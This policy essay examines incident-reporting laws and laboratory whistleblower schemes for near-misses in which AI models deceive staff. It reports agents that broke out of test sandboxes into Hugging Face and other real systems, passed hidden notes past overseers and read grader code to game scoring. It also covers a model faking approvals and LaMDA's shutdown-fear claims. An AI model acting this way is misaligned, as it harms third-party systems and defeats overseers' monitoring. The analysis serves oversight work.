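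Some manipulation falls outside the fourth category. The agent in the AISI incident deceived outsiders rather than its developer. A model that tricks the accounts department into paying an invoice has deceived its developer, but may not have subverted any control on the model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes what appears to be the original version, in which reportable "safety incidents" included events that only suggested a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously when no user had asked it to. That would have covered many near-misses. But the amended version the governor signed in March 2026 closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's law will therefore probably cover about the same near-misses. It usefully adds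 a requirement that reports state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI's article on the Act.

The EU's AI Act is narrower. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, defined as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near-miss usually has none of these results. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It lists near-misses among the things a company should consider when identifying risks, but its reporting deadlines apply to serious incidents. The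 Act's preamble suggests that a model used purely for a company's internal processes may be exempt from these duties, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

The deadlines also differ. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days. California shortens this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The starting point may matter more than the length of the deadline. The New York governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), counts the 72 hours from when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a company that is slow to classify an event gets longer to report it. California counts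 from discovery, and it is unclear whether a laboratory has "discovered" something that only the deceived researcher knows.

### Whether the researcher is protected

SB 53 protects employees who tell their employer or regulators about a violation of the act, or about a danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)). The protection covers only staff whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but a release engineer may not. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel and tell them each month what has been done about their report.

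These rules suit someone who reports a colleague or a manager. They forbid the laboratory from punishing an employee for making a report, but not for the employee's own mistake described in it. If the researcher sues over a dismissal and shows that the report contributed to it, the laboratory must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The researcher could argue that there would have been no dismissal without the report, because the laboratory learned of the mistake only from it. The laboratory could answer that it dismissed the researcher for opening the connection, which its monitoring would have found within days. It is unclear which argument a court would accept. If courts accept the second, better monitoring would reduce the legal protection of employees who report their own mistakes.

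The EU's general whistleblower directive covers reports of AI Act breaches but has the same limitation. New York's final law contains no whistleblower protections, although earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general employment law protects people who report an employer's dangerous practices, but a researcher's own lapse does not fit that description well.

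| Rule | Does it reach a near-miss? | Company's deadline | Protection for someone reporting their own mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days | For the report, if the person's job covers such risks; none for the mistake |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Probably the same | 72 hours | None in the Act |
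| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Usually not | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | For reporting a breach of the Act; none for the mistake |

### What laboratories promise their staff

The laboratories' own policies follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns bars retaliation against employees who report suspected wrongdoing in good faith. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main public commitment on catastrophic risk, Anthropic promised to let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy and to protect them from retaliation. Both are worth having, but a researcher who opened a connection because of what a model said would be reporting their own mistake. That researcher needs to know what happens to people who admit such mistakes, and a ban on retaliation doesn't settle that.

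Staff also judge a policy by what happens to colleagues. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The three deny it, and an open letter they wrote, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), said that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied that the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out.

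No model had deceived these researchers, and they weren't reporting their own mistakes. The claim that colleagues are afraid also comes from the people OpenAI dismissed, not from a survey of those who stayed. But colleagues can't inspect the evidence, so even if OpenAI was right about all three, a cautious employee may now expect worse consequences for telling the company something awkward. The EU's code suggests asking staff anonymously whether they feel comfortable raising concerns, which could show whether this has happened.

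David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned around the same time and called the company's culture "broken" in an essay for The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI laboratories to run more like nuclear plants. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) includes his complaint that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

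Robinson's criticism, as these accounts give it, is more about pace and care than about the punishment of people who report, but it still applies to near-misses. A company that learns by trial and error has to hear about its errors, preferably while they are small, and a researcher facing a launch deadline can easily justify not writing up something that did no damage.

### How the 2026 intrusions came to light

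Two disclosures from July 2026 show how warnings are passed on inside a laboratory, though neither involved a deceived employee. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Semafor noted that, unlike the AISI incident, these intrusions included no obvious attempt to con humans. An OpenAI agent came close when it proposed sending a polite email to the real owner of a dataset to ask for access. The agent raised the concern that this was social engineering, and another agent objected to the proposal.

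OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble early. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents meant to work separately had begun leaving each other notes in an internal service that supplied software packages. In late May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using this message board. On 27 June, an automated alert led responders to the message board again. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity knocked the service offline, and the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, two weeks after the alert.

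The failure in June, at least, was therefore one of judgment rather than silence. Somebody investigated, found roughly the right explanation, and decided that the test could go on. Protecting people who report would not have changed that decision. In August, OpenAI was still developing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who may stop a run. The rules are meant to cover what employees notice as well as what monitors detect. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The company seems less sure how much blame its earlier response deserves. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote "should have".

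After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 stored test runs and within two days had identified all three of its intrusions, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations the company had managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore better evidence of openness than OpenAI's, because OpenAI took responsibility for a break-in that Hugging Face had announced five days earlier. Anthropic's review also shows how one laboratory's disclosure can help another find its own problem.

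Anthropic said it was following a "blameless postmortem culture" and would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The party it chose not to blame was Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests, so the statement is weak evidence of how it would treat one of its own researchers. The same post describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, because a misunderstanding had left the test machines connected to the internet. That may well be correct, but it attributes the incidents to the people who set up the test. A laboratory that explained a deceived employee's near-miss in the same way would be blaming the employee, or whoever wrote the procedure, instead of the model it built.

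Both laboratories' models had also entered somebody else's computers. But when a researcher opens a connection and then closes it, there is no outside victim, so probably nobody else will reveal the event if the researcher and the laboratory keep quiet.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The closest public case of a laboratory employee acting on an internal model's words is that of Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google. In 2021 he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, to see whether it produced discriminatory language. Its replies included claims that it was a person and was afraid of being turned off, and he came to believe it was sentient. In April 2022 he sent executives a document making the case, which Google's reviewers rejected. Lemoine said that LaMDA then asked for a lawyer and that he invited one to his home to talk to it. In June Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality.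 He then made his claims public and published an edited conversation with the model. Google dismissed him in July, calling his claims "wholly unfounded" and saying he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies.

Whether LaMDA manipulated Lemoine is disputed, but on the available evidence he probably persuaded himself with the model's help. The argument for manipulation is that the model's words led him to break Google's rules on its supposed behalf, and that it would have produced such words whether or not they were true. It also told him about spending time with friends and family, which a chatbot can't do. The argument against is that LaMDA was trained to continue a conversation plausibly, and Lemoine's questions invited the answers he got. At one point he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true.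 Nothing published shows LaMDA adjusting its answers to get him to take a particular action, as the AISI agent did when it planned to delay a fake reviewer's comment. Lemoine never accepted that anyone or anything had deceived him.

Google dismissed Lemoine for what he disclosed, not for what he believed, so the case doesn't show that a laboratory would punish someone who admitted to being misled. It does show a gap in any scheme that relies on people reporting themselves. Lemoine told his superiors about his conversations with the model months before he left, but he presented them as a discovery. An employee who is still convinced by a model won't see a mistake to report, so colleagues or monitoring will have to detect it.

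### Stored transcripts and small teams

The earlier model of the choice to report weighs the punishment for a mistake (S) against the extra penalty for concealing it (C) and the chance of discovery (d). Rearranging it gives the harshest punishment at which a purely self-interested employee will still come forward:

S < dC / (1 − d)

Laboratories can raise d far above what most employers could manage, because they can store what their models write. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes heavy internal use of its Claude Opus 4.6 model and lists automatic monitoring of staff's use of its coding tool. But a stored transcript leads to discovery only if somebody, or some software, reviews it and recognises what it shows. With invented figures, and C at 10:

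| What happens to the transcripts | Chance of discovery (d) | Employee reports if S is below |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads them, but a colleague may notice | 5% | 0.5 |
| The laboratory reviews half and recognises 40% of the near-misses in them | 20% | 2.5 |
| It reviews all of them and recognises 40% | 40% | 6.7 |
| It reviews all of them and recognises 90% | 90% | 90 |

Secrecy, by contrast, discourages reporting by raising S. Under a written policy, the penalty may be only a mild warning, worth 1, but a researcher on a confidential project may also expect to lose their place on it, which might add another 5. With S at 6, the researcher stays quiet in the first two rows. Small teams also discourage reporting, because an anonymous reporter is easy to identify when only four people have access to the model and the logs show who was using it at the time.

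Reports from staff would still be useful even if monitoring gets good enough to reach the bottom row. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. That is a strong argument for monitoring, but OpenAI had by then improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, and the next model may deceive people in a way nobody has yet described. Anthropic's runs from April sat in storage until late July, when another company's announcement prompted it to look. A researcher who reports a near-miss the same afternoon gives the laboratory a reason to look and can point to the right transcript.

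Monitoring is weakest when an employee almost acted. The transcript shows a false approval that the researcher apparently ignored, but not that the researcher believed it for ten minutes and stopped only because a colleague walked past. Since the chance of detection is close to zero here, even slight embarrassment can keep a self-interested person quiet. Laboratories will hear of these cases only if reporting them has no negative consequences for the employee and takes a minute or two.

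### Designs for a reporting scheme

A laboratory could promise not to dismiss employees, cut their pay or demand repayment if they report within a fixed time of realising that a model misled them. American pilots get ten days under their reporting scheme, but that is too long for a laboratory. OpenAI's agents found and shared leaked passwords on 10 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers the next day. A 24-hour limit would suit that speed better, but if protection ended completely after a day, a researcher who hesitated overnight would have a strong reason to stay quiet. It would be better to increase the punishment only slightly over the rest of the week.

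The time for reporting should run from when the employee realises they were deceived, or plainly should have. A model might claim that an approval is confidential and tell the employee not to discuss it with colleagues. The employee's silence is then a result of the deception, and it would be unfair to treat it as concealment.

The promise shouldn't include keeping the same access. A laboratory may need to suspend a researcher's permissions while it works out what the model did, and someone as convinced as Lemoine might keep helping the model. But staff will see a suspension as a punishment unless it is short, doesn't affect their pay, and ends with their permissions restored if the investigation finds no recklessness.

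A second design sends reports to somebody outside the laboratory. California's and New York's reporting systems will take reports from the public as well as from developers, but only about critical safety incidents, and with no promise about how the reporter's own mistake will be treated. A body that collected near-misses from several laboratories could do more by removing names and project details and publishing the lesson without revealing which four-person team it came from. It could also warn the other laboratories, so that they could search their own records without waiting for a public scandal.

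Everything interesting in such a report is probably confidential. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak says that talking to METR was his job. Whoever is right, employees can't safely use an outside channel if they learn only afterwards what they were allowed to share. The laboratory and the outside body would have to agree in advance on a form and a list of what staff may put in it, and the laboratory would have to promise not to discipline anyone who kept to that list.

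Neither design should protect concealment or recklessness. Excluding concealment is easier, and it encourages reporting. At a 20% chance of discovery, raising the added penalty for concealment, C, from 10 to 30 raises the highest punishment at which people still report from 2.5 to 7.5, which is enough to get a report from a researcher who fears losing a place on the project. Recklessness needs a narrow definition that staff can apply to themselves before they report, such as "opened a connection after the model's approval turned out to be missing from the security team's records". "Failed to show proper scepticism towards the model" is too broad, because it describes nearly everyone a model has deceived.

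### Security and accountability

A file of near-misses also lists the lies that work on a laboratory's staff, which an outsider or a model could use. During the Hugging Face incident, some of OpenAI's agents read the published paper and code for the test they were taking to work out how the grader would score them. It would be unwise to store near-miss reports where internal models can search them, or to let the reports enter training data. This risk favors a small, closed reporting system, which may conflict with sharing lessons between laboratories. A compromise would be to share the type of deception and the control that failed, but not the wording of the deception.

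The accountability objection is that laboratory staff should know better than anyone that models can deceive, and that their mistakes could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Someone who gives a powerful model internet access just because it asked politely may not deserve much sympathy. This objection has some force, and it supports a stricter view of recklessness inside a laboratory than in an ordinary office. It is a weaker reason to punish honest mistakes, because the public's main interest in a near-miss is that the laboratory learns its model will lie to get around a control, and the researcher may be the only person who can report this.

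More worryingly, the scheme could protect the company, because a laboratory could label embarrassing incidents "confidential learning" and not tell regulators about them. Immunity should therefore cover only the person who reports, and the laboratory should keep its own legal duties, including any duty to notify California within 15 days. Lawyers may still object, because a written report could become evidence in a later lawsuit against the laboratory. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but that may not keep them out of court.

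Outsiders also can't tell much from the number of reports, since a laboratory with few may have honest models or frightened staff. A laboratory could estimate how many lies go unreported by occasionally instructing an internal model to claim, falsely but harmlessly, that something has been approved, and counting how many staff report it. If staff report 30% of these planted lies and have also reported 12 real ones, the true number of real lies is probably nearer 40. The estimate assumes that real lies are about as easy to notice as planted ones, which is doubtful when the model chooses its own lies. Staff might also start to assume that any lie they catch is a drill, so the laboratory would have to ask them to report suspected drills too, and thank them either way.
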